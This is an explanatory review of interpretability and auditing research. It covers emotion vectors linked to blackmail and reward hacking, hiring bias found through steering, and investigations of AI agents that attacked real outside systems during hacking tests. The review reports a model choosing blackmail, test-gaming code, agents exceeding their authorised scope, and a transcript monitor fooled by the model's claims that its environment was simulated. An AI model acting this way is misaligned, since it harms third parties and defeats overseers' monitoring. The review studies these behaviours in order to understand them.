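*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Missing a rare feature adds little to the total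 error, so training does little to make the autoencoder learn it. This is a particular problem for safety, where the features of most interest, such as a representation of deceiving the user, may well be rare.

The researchers then trained autoencoders on a real model while keeping each feature's direction close to a random starting point. The features were nearly as easy to describe as those from ordinary training (0.88 against 0.90) and at least as good for editing facts. This baseline was only partly random, because directions could move until their cosine similarity with the starting direction fell to 0.8. A direction of length 1 could therefore have a learned component of length up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. With completely fixed directions, the score for editing facts dropped from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62, so the editing test can detect some learning, but the description test barely can. Korznikov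 and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes to make such comparisons routine. A researcher runs the whole analysis on the real network and on B networks with random weights, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

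If the real network beats all 20 random networks, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Méloux and colleagues call this a low bar and suggest harder comparisons, such as with a partly trained version of the network or one trained on shuffled labels. For example, the hospital could compare its screening network with one trained on the same applications with the college names shuffled. If a method reports an equally strong influence of the college in both networks, it isn't detecting what the real one learned. Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to state how uncertain an explanation is and which rival explanations remain.

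### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

An explanation could fail these checks and still be useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes did better and needed little compute, so the team gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

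The task suited probes because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that this explains most of the negative results. They consider autoencoders weaker for acting on known concepts but powerful for discovering unknown ones. The test on the model that opposed AI regulation partly supports this view, since the autoencoder pointed to a subject that the agent had rarely raised. But better prompting helped more than the autoencoder did, even though this was a discovery task.

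### How much reliability to expect

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott conclude from such disappointments that large models are complex systems, like brains or the weather, and that nobody should expect to compress one into an explanation a person can grasp. They recommend working from the top down, by studying and controlling broad patterns of representation and behaviour instead of neurons and circuits. The 100,000-edge circuits for a simple choice of verb support their point about compression. Their argument is weaker against partial explanations, such as a single direction that affects tool calls, and these are often all an auditor needs.

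Neel Nanda made a narrower claim the same year in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He does not expect interpretability or behavioural tests to give high confidence that a very capable system is not deceiving people. He still wants interpretability as one of several defences, since it may fail in different ways from other methods.

The rates from AuditBench show how little a clean audit can mean. Suppose that one model in ten hides a harmful behaviour, and that an audit finds it 22% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model hides one is still

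(0.1 × 0.78) / (0.1 × 0.78 + 0.9) ≈ 0.08

down from 0.10. With a success rate of 58%, it would be about 0.045. An audit that does find something is far more informative, because the auditors can then confirm the behaviour by prompting the model.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful, arguing in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that studying the mechanism could expose faults that plausible answers hide. For example, a model might translate "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". A neuron that promotes "el" might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men. If all the doctors in the training data are men, both descriptions fit. But they give different predictions for a sentence about a man who is not a doctor, and a useful interpretation has to predict how the neuron responds to that sentence.

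This hope is conditional. Lee and colleagues require an interpretation to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they judge that no current family of methods clearly meets all three standards. They rate probes as reproducible but only possibly falsifiable or predictive, and sparse autoencoders as not reproducible. So they and Nanda largely agree about the current state of the methods. They disagree with Hendrycks and Hiscott about whether better methods are worth pursuing, which no trial on today's networks can settle.

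### Implanted and natural behaviours

The audit results apply to secrets that a model picks up in ordinary training only if implanted secrets are similar, and there are reasons to doubt that they are. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour with a short, separate round of training, and other research has found that such narrow training leaves easily readable traces in the activations. A behaviour that emerged gradually from a huge mixture of data might be more diffuse and harder to find. The large gap between models taught with documents and those taught with conversations also shows that the implanting method can determine which tools appear to work.

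A model may lack the behaviour that was supposed to be implanted in it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, and only seven clearly showed the intended behaviour. An auditor who reported nothing unusual about one of the other six might have been right.

Kane and colleagues also studied behaviours that nobody had implanted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has no means of running any, but it took other researchers a large automated search to find prompts that trigger this. Kane and colleagues briefly trained the model on blatant examples of the behaviour, while allowing only a small random share of the trainable weights to change. The idea is that a model needs less change to show a behaviour it already has than to learn a new one. They measured

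recovered share = score when only some weights can change / score when all of them can

With 5% of the weights free to change, the recovered share was 0.64 for the natural behaviour, claiming to have run code, and 0.00 for two behaviours the search had not found in this model, lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs. Implanted behaviours gave a similar result in four of five small models, so the natural behaviour resembled them in at least this respect.

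An auditor must already suspect a particular behaviour to use the test, because it requires written examples of that behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not compared the test with other methods in a realistic audit. The test also relies only on behaviour, so the hospital would learn from a positive result that its network was disposed to favour certain colleges, but not which computation to repair.

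## Experiments on morally weighty decisions

The hospital's network favours certain colleges for reasons nobody can locate, and researchers have studied a closely similar problem in language models that screen job applicants. Their work is one of several lines of experiment on actions that people judge right or wrong, such as turning down an applicant, blackmailing an executive, cheating on a task or refusing a request. In each case, researchers changed a model's behaviour by changing something inside it, but what they changed need not be the model's reason for acting. For example, a vector that makes the hospital's network reject everybody might have nothing to do with why it ordinarily rejects anyone. To count as a reason, a representation must at least carry some consideration about the case and affect the action when nobody is interfering, and many philosophers require more.

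### Race and gender in hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had eight language models decide whether to interview applicants for IT jobs. They made copies of real résumés that differed only in details such as the name and pronouns, which signalled whether the applicant was Black or White and male or female. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, one of which explicitly prohibited both favouring and disfavouring historically disadvantaged groups.

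With a simple prompt, the models treated the copies almost identically. The researchers then added details a real employer would include, namely the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Gaps in interview rates appeared, although the instructions against discrimination had not changed. The table shows these gaps in percentage points for four open models with Meta as the employer, averaged over the four instructions. A positive number means a higher interview rate for Black or female applicants.

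| Model | Race: simple prompt | Race: Meta prompt | Race: after editing | Gender: Meta prompt | Gender: after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 6.8 | 2.4 |

Commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed race gaps of 6–9 points with the same Meta prompt. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer mostly removed these gaps, but they came back when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

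To edit the open models, Karvonen and Marks first needed directions for race and gender. They ran each model on a separate set of invented scenarios, averaged its activations for each group, and took the difference. They divided each number in the difference by how much that number normally varies, then scaled the result to a vector u of length 1. If m is the midpoint between the two groups' average readings along u, the edit is

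h ← h − (u · h − m) u

If one group's readings average 1 and the other's average 3, every applicant's reading is set to 2. The researchers made this change at every layer and every token. They chose the midpoint because setting the reading to zero, as ordinary ablation does, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit worked well on average, but some failures don't show in the averages because gaps in opposite directions cancel. Under one of the four instructions, Gemma-3 12B's gender gap grew from 3.6 points to 5.4. Under another, it went from 0.5 points in favour of women to 3.2 in favour of men. The same model also became more lenient, going from accepting 48% of White applicants and 59% of Black applicants to accepting 67% of both. Equalising the two rates would not by itself raise both above 59%, so the edit must have changed something besides the influence of race.

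A second experiment resembles the hospital's case even more closely. The researchers replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. Two of the colleges, Howard and Morehouse, are historically Black, and the other two, Georgetown and Emory, are mostly White. Mistral Small 24B favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. After the edit, it favoured applicants from the mostly White colleges by 1.0 point. The researchers had derived the edit from scenarios that never involved these colleges. This suggests the college mattered largely because of what it implied about race, though the colleges differ in other respects too.

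None of this was visible in what the models wrote. Karvonen and Marks searched the commercial models' reasoning for mentions of race or gender, both by keyword and with GPT-4o, and found none. They then looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic details changed, and its reasoning never mentioned those details. In one pair, it gave two explanations that would each look reasonable on their own. It accepted "Tamika Williams" on the grounds that her government experience was transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military.

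This study comes closer than most to finding a reason. The matched résumés show that the demographic details affected decisions even when the activations were not edited, and the edit shows that much of the effect passed through a representation the researchers could identify in advance. They could not explain why realistic detail makes a model start using that representation. They suspected Meta's language about diversity, but the gaps stayed about as large when they deleted it. Because they edited every layer at once, the experiment does not show where in the network race starts to affect the decision.

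### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

Race is a fact about the applicant, but the representations of emotion in the next experiments are harder to classify as considerations at all. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate", and turned each into a vector in four steps.

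1. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each word, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion.
2. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They subtracted the average over all the emotions, leaving what was distinctive about each one.
4. They removed the directions that accounted for half of the variation in emotionally neutral text, since these probably reflected topic or style.

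The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. When a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain and only the dose varied between prompts, the reading for "afraid" rose and the one for "calm" fell as the dose became dangerous. The vectors also affected the model's stated preferences. When choosing between pairs of activities from a set of 64, the model tended to prefer those that activated pleasant emotions. Steering with "blissful" while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on the Elo scale used in chess, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

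Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the company's own summary of the study, describes a test of whether a model would resort to blackmail. As in the safety test by Gurnee and colleagues, the model played an e-mail assistant that an executive, who was having an affair, planned to replace. Few would dispute that the assistant should not blackmail him. An early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, though the released model rarely does. Steering with "desperate" raised the rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. Subtracting "calm" produced some extreme replies, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

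Emotions other than desperation also affected how often the model chose blackmail. Moderate steering with "angry" increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the secret as a threat. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail.

The second test used programming tasks with requirements that no legitimate solution could meet. One asked for a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The model's first answer was correct but too slow. It then found a mathematical property shared by all the test lists and used it to write a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. Researchers call this reward hacking. The reading for "desperate" rose with each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed. Steering with "desperate" increased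 the rate of cheating, and steering with "calm" reduced it.

The text the model wrote when it cheated depended on which vector the researchers had changed. When they reduced "calm", the model wrote capitalised outbursts and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. When they increased "desperate", cheating rose by just as much, but the reasoning was sometimes orderly and showed no emotion. Someone monitoring only the text would have been warned by the outbursts but not by the orderly reasoning, which, as in the hiring study, left out something that had changed the action.

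It is much less clear that desperation was a reason for the blackmail than that race was a reason for the interviews. The "desperate" reading rises before the blackmail even without steering, which is some evidence that it plays a role. Adding more of the vector also has an effect, but the two findings together do not establish that the rise causes the blackmail when there is no steering. A more direct test would hold the reading at its usual low level throughout the scenario and measure how far the blackmail rate falls from 22%. Adding "calm" is not an equivalent test, because it could discourage blackmail in some other way.

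Even a positive result would leave open what the vector represents. According to Sofroniew and colleagues, emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current stretch of text, not a lasting state of the assistant. The "desperate" vector is also active while the model processes the executive's pleading e-mails. In the assistant's reply, it spikes as the model reasons that only seven minutes remain. The model's reason for acting may therefore be the deadline or the threat of replacement, with the vector adding to the pressure to act on that reason. Similarly, desperation can explain why a person steals without being the reason they would give for stealing.

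Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that even the functional label is only partly justified, because emotions in animals reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, whereas the vectors modulate output without that wider reorganisation. The objection matters less here, since manipulating the vectors would affect blackmail whatever they were called.

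### Emotion vectors in open models

Outside researchers have reproduced the emotion vectors more successfully than the vectors' effects on behavior. *Gemotions*, a replication on Google's Gemma4-31B, generated 171,000 stories, found a similar arrangement of emotions, and then ran the blackmail scenario 100 times in each of four conditions.

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| "Calm" subtracted | 91% |
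| "Desperate" added | 89% |
| None | 86% |
| "Calm" added | 82% |

The rates fall in the order Anthropic's results would predict, but 100 runs per condition are too few to support the project's claim that this proves a causal effect. With that many runs, chance alone would very often produce a gap of three points, and would produce one as wide as that between 82% and 91% about one time in sixteen. The baseline of 86% also left little room for any vector to raise the rate.

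*Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* reports that most of its checks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded, but steering had the opposite of the expected effect. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked as intended in all nine models it tested, but it measured only the change in the emotion reading itself, which is little evidence of whether a model would behave worse. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) examined only how the vectors are arranged, and warns that Claude wrote the stories used to extract them.

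Usman (2026), in *Under Pressure*, also gave impossible programming tasks to two very small Qwen models, varying the tone of a follow-up message. The 0.8-billion-parameter model used the language of shortcuts in 11 of 20 runs after a "pressure" message and in none after a calm one. But the pressure message also stated that a narrow shortcut was acceptable. Messages that conveyed urgency or threat without that permission produced such language in only 3 and 2 runs, respectively, and Usman concludes that permission was the stronger trigger. The urgent message shifted the model's activations furthest from the calm baseline, so the size of an internal difference does not reliably predict how much an action will change.

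He also steered both models on four questions that offered an honest option and a shortcut. Adding the pressure vector raised the probability of the shortcut from 51.8% to 58.7% in the larger model but lowered it from 15.8% to 11.8% in the smaller one. Four questions are weak evidence, but together with the Llama result they are a reason not to assume that the findings on Sonnet 4.5 apply to other models.

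### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Refusal is the moral decision that chatbots make most often, and the usual standard is that they should decline harmful requests and help with harmless ones. Researchers have known since 2024 that a single direction strongly affects whether a model refuses. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues showed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) that models represent harmfulness separately from this refusal direction, which many had taken to represent harmfulness itself.

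One study compared a model's activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. The model's mistakes were the useful cases, because it had answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Activations grouped by whether the request was harmful at the end of the request, and by whether the model was about to answer or refuse at the end of the prompt. Some harmful requests that the model answered still had activations like those of other harmful requests, and some harmless requests that it refused had activations like those of other harmless ones.

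Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can produce a refusal, so refusals alone could not show that the two differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader pointed out that "No" is an answer to the question, not a refusal to respond. The authors replied that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by promoting words that a refusal would use.

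That reply weakens part of the conclusion. If the refusal direction promotes words like "No", an answer of "No" does not show that the model's judgement of the request stayed the same. The experiment still shows that the directions have different effects, and the harmfulness direction looks more like a reason than the refusal direction does. It varies with the harmfulness of the request, which ought to affect the decision, and changing it alters both the model's assessment and its action. The refusal direction is closer to a control that triggers the action without supplying a reason for it, much as the tool-call vector that Gong and colleagues found worked largely by undoing a suppression. Because the two directions are separate, a model that represents harm correctly may still not act on that representation, which matters when judging whether its decisions are sound.

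A request can also be wrong for reasons other than harm. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested how much of a model's wider moral information influences refusal. He used 42 pairs of similarly worded requests, one harmful and one harmless, in the open model OLMo-3, and patched activations from one to the other only along directions that represent moral content. Patching one such direction reproduced 5% of the full effect on an internal signal for moral judgement, and patching 16 reproduced 66%. For the matching refusal signal, patching three directions reproduced 27% of the full effect, and patching 16 reproduced no more. Patching a single direction for harm reproduced 33% of the full effect on the refusal signal.

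This evidence suggests that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm and makes little use of the other moral information the model uses to judge right and wrong. Such a model might handle dangerous requests properly but miss requests that are unfair or dishonest without seeming harmful. The result is tentative because the study measured internal signals instead of refusals, and an interval for the difference between the two signals included zero. In a related test, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of even the most harmful requests. The pattern also does not hold in Llama-3.1-8B, where the moral directions carried 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement. Refusal in that model seems to draw on moral content broadly.

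### Circuits for moral judgement

If models have a general capacity for moral judgement, a circuit might perform it. Several researchers have labelled neurons or features "moral" because they respond differently to moral and neutral sentences. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) is the most thorough test of such labels so far and covers 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

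One of the researchers' examples is the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model has to complete. The prompt concerns morality, asks for a judgement of someone's conduct and contains the word "morally", so a component that affects the answer could be responding to any of these. The researchers therefore wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a word or so, one better and one worse. Some pairs were moral (comforting or mocking a crying child). Others involved a different kind of norm, such as prudence, manners, taste or the proper use of evidence (verifying a surprising statistic before citing it, or trusting it). A third group described things that are good or bad without judging anyone. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 passed. The annotators' agreement is the standard for which version is better.

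Using an earlier set of moral pairs, the researchers had picked out ten attention heads in each model that seemed to be moral. They patched every head's output from the better version into the worse one and recorded the effect e on the model's preference for approving words. Raw effects were misleading, because in their first comparison almost every head had a larger effect on moral prompts than on the neutral controls. They therefore used each head's share of the total:

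share of head i = |e_i| / Σ_j |e_j|

The ten heads' combined share was not larger on moral pairs than on pairs about manners or prudence, as it would be if the heads were specifically moral. The ratio of their share on moral pairs to their share on other norms, averaged over the 14 models, was 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. The models use the same heads to judge a theft, a rude remark and a careless shortcut. When the prompt did not contain "morally", the heads also had about the same share on phrases in which something good or bad merely happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle.

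These heads contribute to the models' ordinary judgements. Replacing their output with its average removed about a fifth of the models' preference for the better version of a moral pair. On 400 sentences from ETHICS, an existing set of everyday moral scenarios, the same replacement removed 37–39% of the difference in how the models judged acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1–3% for ten random heads.

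Sparse autoencoder features were worse candidates for moral representations. The ones that had seemed moral mostly detected the word "morally". They were nearly as active on "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as on a real moral question, and barely active on moral questions without that word. Without the pairs about harvests and manners, the researchers could easily have reported these as moral features.

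The models represent which kind of norm is at stake. When completing "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the annotators' category in 81–92% of cases. That information has only a small effect on the verdict. In seven of the eight models tested this way, removing or swapping the direction for moral words weakened moral judgements by 2–11% and other judgements by less. Some pairs differed only in who would be hurt, such as driving off without fastening a child's seatbelt versus one's own. The model judged the risk to others more severely in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and less severely in none. No component that the researchers found accounted for more than a small part of this difference.

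This study has the best controls of all these studies but provides the least evidence about the models' reasons. It shows which heads help to turn a description of conduct into approval or disapproval, but not which facts about the conduct those heads respond to. Liga and colleagues say they cannot tell exactly what the heads compute. Each judgement is also a single word at the end of a short phrase. When the researchers instead asked the models to choose between the two versions in each moral pair, labelled A and B, removing the heads had a larger effect than removing any of the random sets in only 6 of the 14 models. In the others, the heads that help a model call an act wrong may have little effect on whether it would choose that act.

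## Investigations of harmful actions by real AI agents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents whose actions affected real people showed a gap between how they judged an act and whether they chose it. During a test of its hacking ability, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that outside companies' systems installed, and it used what it obtained to enter one company's database.

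The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to retrieve a secret from a simulated network. The model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The model repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was simulated. If it acted because it believed this, its main fault was a factual mistake, but if it would have acted the same way without the belief, the fault lies in how it turned what it represented into action. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of the case that used four methods to distinguish between these explanations.

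### What the model wrote and what it could recognise

Researchers first read the model's chain of thought. In 72% of the actions they analysed, the model described its tools' output as part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not address whether the output was real. It clearly treated the output as real in three cases, about 1%. In one of these, it wrote that a website's defences against bots smelled like the real internet. In the next action, it wrote that going ahead on the real internet would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

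The researchers then showed each observation by itself to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the observations to be evidence of a real system. The model could therefore recognise the signs, but something about its situation during the run kept it from doing so.

However, the gap between 79% and 1% overstates the bias. The copies had to answer the question, while the model in the run often ignored it, and they had not read the statement that there was no internet access. A single sign of reality also shouldn't convince someone who has good reason to expect a simulation. Suppose the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each sign is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. One sign reduces the odds to 33 to 1. Five independent signs multiply the odds of reality by 3⁵ = 243, so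 reality becomes about 2.5 times as likely as a simulation.

In practice, signs of reality are not independent, because a very thorough simulation would produce all of them. The odds should still move towards reality, but more slowly than this. Instead, the model tended to treat these signs as evidence of how elaborate the simulation was.

### Questions to a paused model

For the second method, researchers cut the transcript off at many points, inserted a question from a human and sampled the model's answer. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, about 88% of answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the software around action 1,400, even though the model had been collecting evidence throughout that the systems were real.

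The agent's own earlier text may have been part of the reason. Twice during the run, software replaced the long transcript with a summary. The share of answers that acknowledged real effects fell to near zero after the first summary but rose to about 40% after the second.

Acknowledgements of harm rose from 13% to 27% when researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. When the model admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

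When a model gives two contradictory answers, it may have no settled estimate and be producing a new one for each question. Both answers could then be sincere, and neither would be a good guide to why the model acted. Anthropic therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that at least one of the answers cannot be an honest report of what the model believes.

### Rerunning the transcript with different evidence

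The third method, resampling, does not depend on the model's account of itself. Researchers edit the transcript at some point, run the model many times from there, and compare how often it takes the action:

effect of an edit = P(action | edited transcript) − P(action | original transcript)

This method intervenes on the input, like Karvonen and Marks's matched résumés, so it requires no access to activations. In one edit, just before the model committed to publishing the software, researchers added signs of a real system, such as genuine security certificates. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox, the closed environment set up for the test, stayed at about 45%. At an earlier point, when the model was only exploring, it acted outside the sandbox in about 74% to 89% of runs,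 whether researchers added signs of reality, signs of a simulation or nothing.

If a belief in the simulation had permitted the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common. Either the model's statements about reality had little to do with its choice, or it was willing to continue as long as it had any doubt that the target was real. Another edit favours the second explanation. When researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the software by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Information about reality could therefore change the model's action, but apparently only when it was unambiguous. An e-mail assistant would behave like this if it represented doubt about an address but gave that doubt so little weight that it sent the message unless it was certain the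 address was wrong.

The model also tended to carry on with what it was already doing. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did.

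These experiments all began partway through a run, with the model's earlier behavior still in the transcript, so they are better evidence of what makes the model continue an attack than of what made it start one. In the longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the tool responses, and language models graded the results. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate.

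### An agent that thought it had permission

Researchers also used resampling to study a separate incident in the same assessment, in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. This model did not call its target simulated. It answered yes 89% of the time when researchers asked whether the company was real, and 75% of the time when they asked whether it was authorised to access the company's system.

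| Change to the transcript | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was real and years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A message in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% |

Most of the remaining 23% only read data, such as public pages. More evidence that the company was real made no clear difference, but evidence about permission did.

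A third agent, an internal research model, broke into an outside system and stopped once it recognised a real company's name. When researchers reran the agent from that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, and in no runs when they replaced the name with a fictional one. It backed off in every run when they began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real. In another test, they gave it an explicit way to abandon a broken task without penalty, and it used it in every run within four turns of finding its original target gone.

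All three agents attacked outsiders while working on an exercise, but each changed its behaviour in response to different information. A clearer statement of what was permitted would probably have stopped Opus 4.7, and a way to give up might have stopped the research model. Mythos 5 is the most worrying because it took so much to change its behaviour.

### What the activations added

In the fourth method, researchers looked for differences between the model's text and its internal state. They used natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a paragraph, and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

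When Mythos 5 was describing its environment as simulated, the template lens found raised readings for uncertainty words, such as "probably" and "perhaps", at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The autoencoder results hinted at similar uncertainty. For 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly referred to a simulation, the autoencoders' descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text did not raise that possibility.

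Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive by itself and only a weak sign that the model had doubts it did not write down. Autoencoders can produce made-up content, and a list of single-word scores is hard to interpret. Results from both tools also depend on details of how researchers apply them. Agreement between the two makes it more likely that a concept was present in the activations, which meets Harding's information condition but not her use condition.

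The word "real" is also ambiguous. One description referred to a real payment page that had loaded, which might mean only that the page worked. A useful comparison would be how often the autoencoders describe things as real when the model is in a simulation and correctly writes that it is in one.

The researchers also applied the autoencoders to answers in which the model told a questioner that its actions were harmless and its environment was simulated. In 103 of 2,430 such answers, about 4%, the descriptions repeatedly referred to rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic suggests that these descriptions may just summarise the text, rather than show that the model was making excuses, because the model was in fact arguing that its environment was simulated and probably would have continued afterwards.

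The research model allowed a better comparison. Descriptions of rationalisation appeared consistently in 10 of 210 answers in which it wrote that it would not attack a real target but continued anyway. Researchers found no reliable sign of them in answers where it treated the target as real and stopped. But an answer in which the model stops needs no argument for continuing, so this comparison doesn't rule out the benign reading either.

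### A claim about belief, withdrawn

On 30 July, Anthropic had given a simpler explanation, describing the incidents as closer to operational failures and stating that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Its evidence was that Claude kept calling the internet a simulation in its chain of thought. In September, Anthropic withdrew the claim about Claude's belief, writing that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. It explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

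The assessment found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. It instead describes biased reasoning, which favours whatever reading of the evidence lets the model carry on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Resampling avoids some of that difficulty because researchers can measure how evidence affects the model's actions without first deciding what the model believed.

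Safeguards can also fail when they accept the chain of thought as true. An automated monitor that read the transcript afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's references to a simulation led the monitor to classify the actions as allowed. When researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

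### A second incident

Also in July 2026, during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into the software of a real developer uninvolved in the tests. This time the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs. The institute published its own analysis the same day, in October.

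The institute's researchers used edited text, direct questions and the chain of thought. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started with the summary that replaces a long transcript when it no longer fits in the model's memory. They added as many as 16 clarifications to it, each suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person unrelated to the test or that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation.

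With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, so the true rate of continuing is above about 89% with 95% confidence. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

This discrepancy between answers and actions appeared in six of the seven models the researchers compared, but it depended on the question. When they asked whether the developer was real, instead of whether a real person would come to harm, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly showed it.

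Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the developer was simulated. The most common was that the developer must be artificial because there was a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. Other arguments were circular, for example that the exercise must have a solution and so the developer must be part of it. Mythos 5 used such bad arguments more than the other models, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so lack of ability does not explain them.

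The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the developer was real, and they treat this as a sign of motivated reasoning. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the developer was real, so only a model arguing otherwise had to rely on bad arguments. The continued attacks after 16 clarifications are much stronger evidence that the model's conclusion did not follow from what it had read.

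### Better training or better recognition of tests

Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that its successors behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed, while the institute cannot rule out that newer models hold back because they recognise that they are being tested.

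Anthropic's September assessment and the institute's October report differ on the size of the improvement. The figures below come from the simulated hacking exercises in each.

| Model | Anthropic: runs with any severely harmful action | Järviniemi and colleagues: runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
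| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
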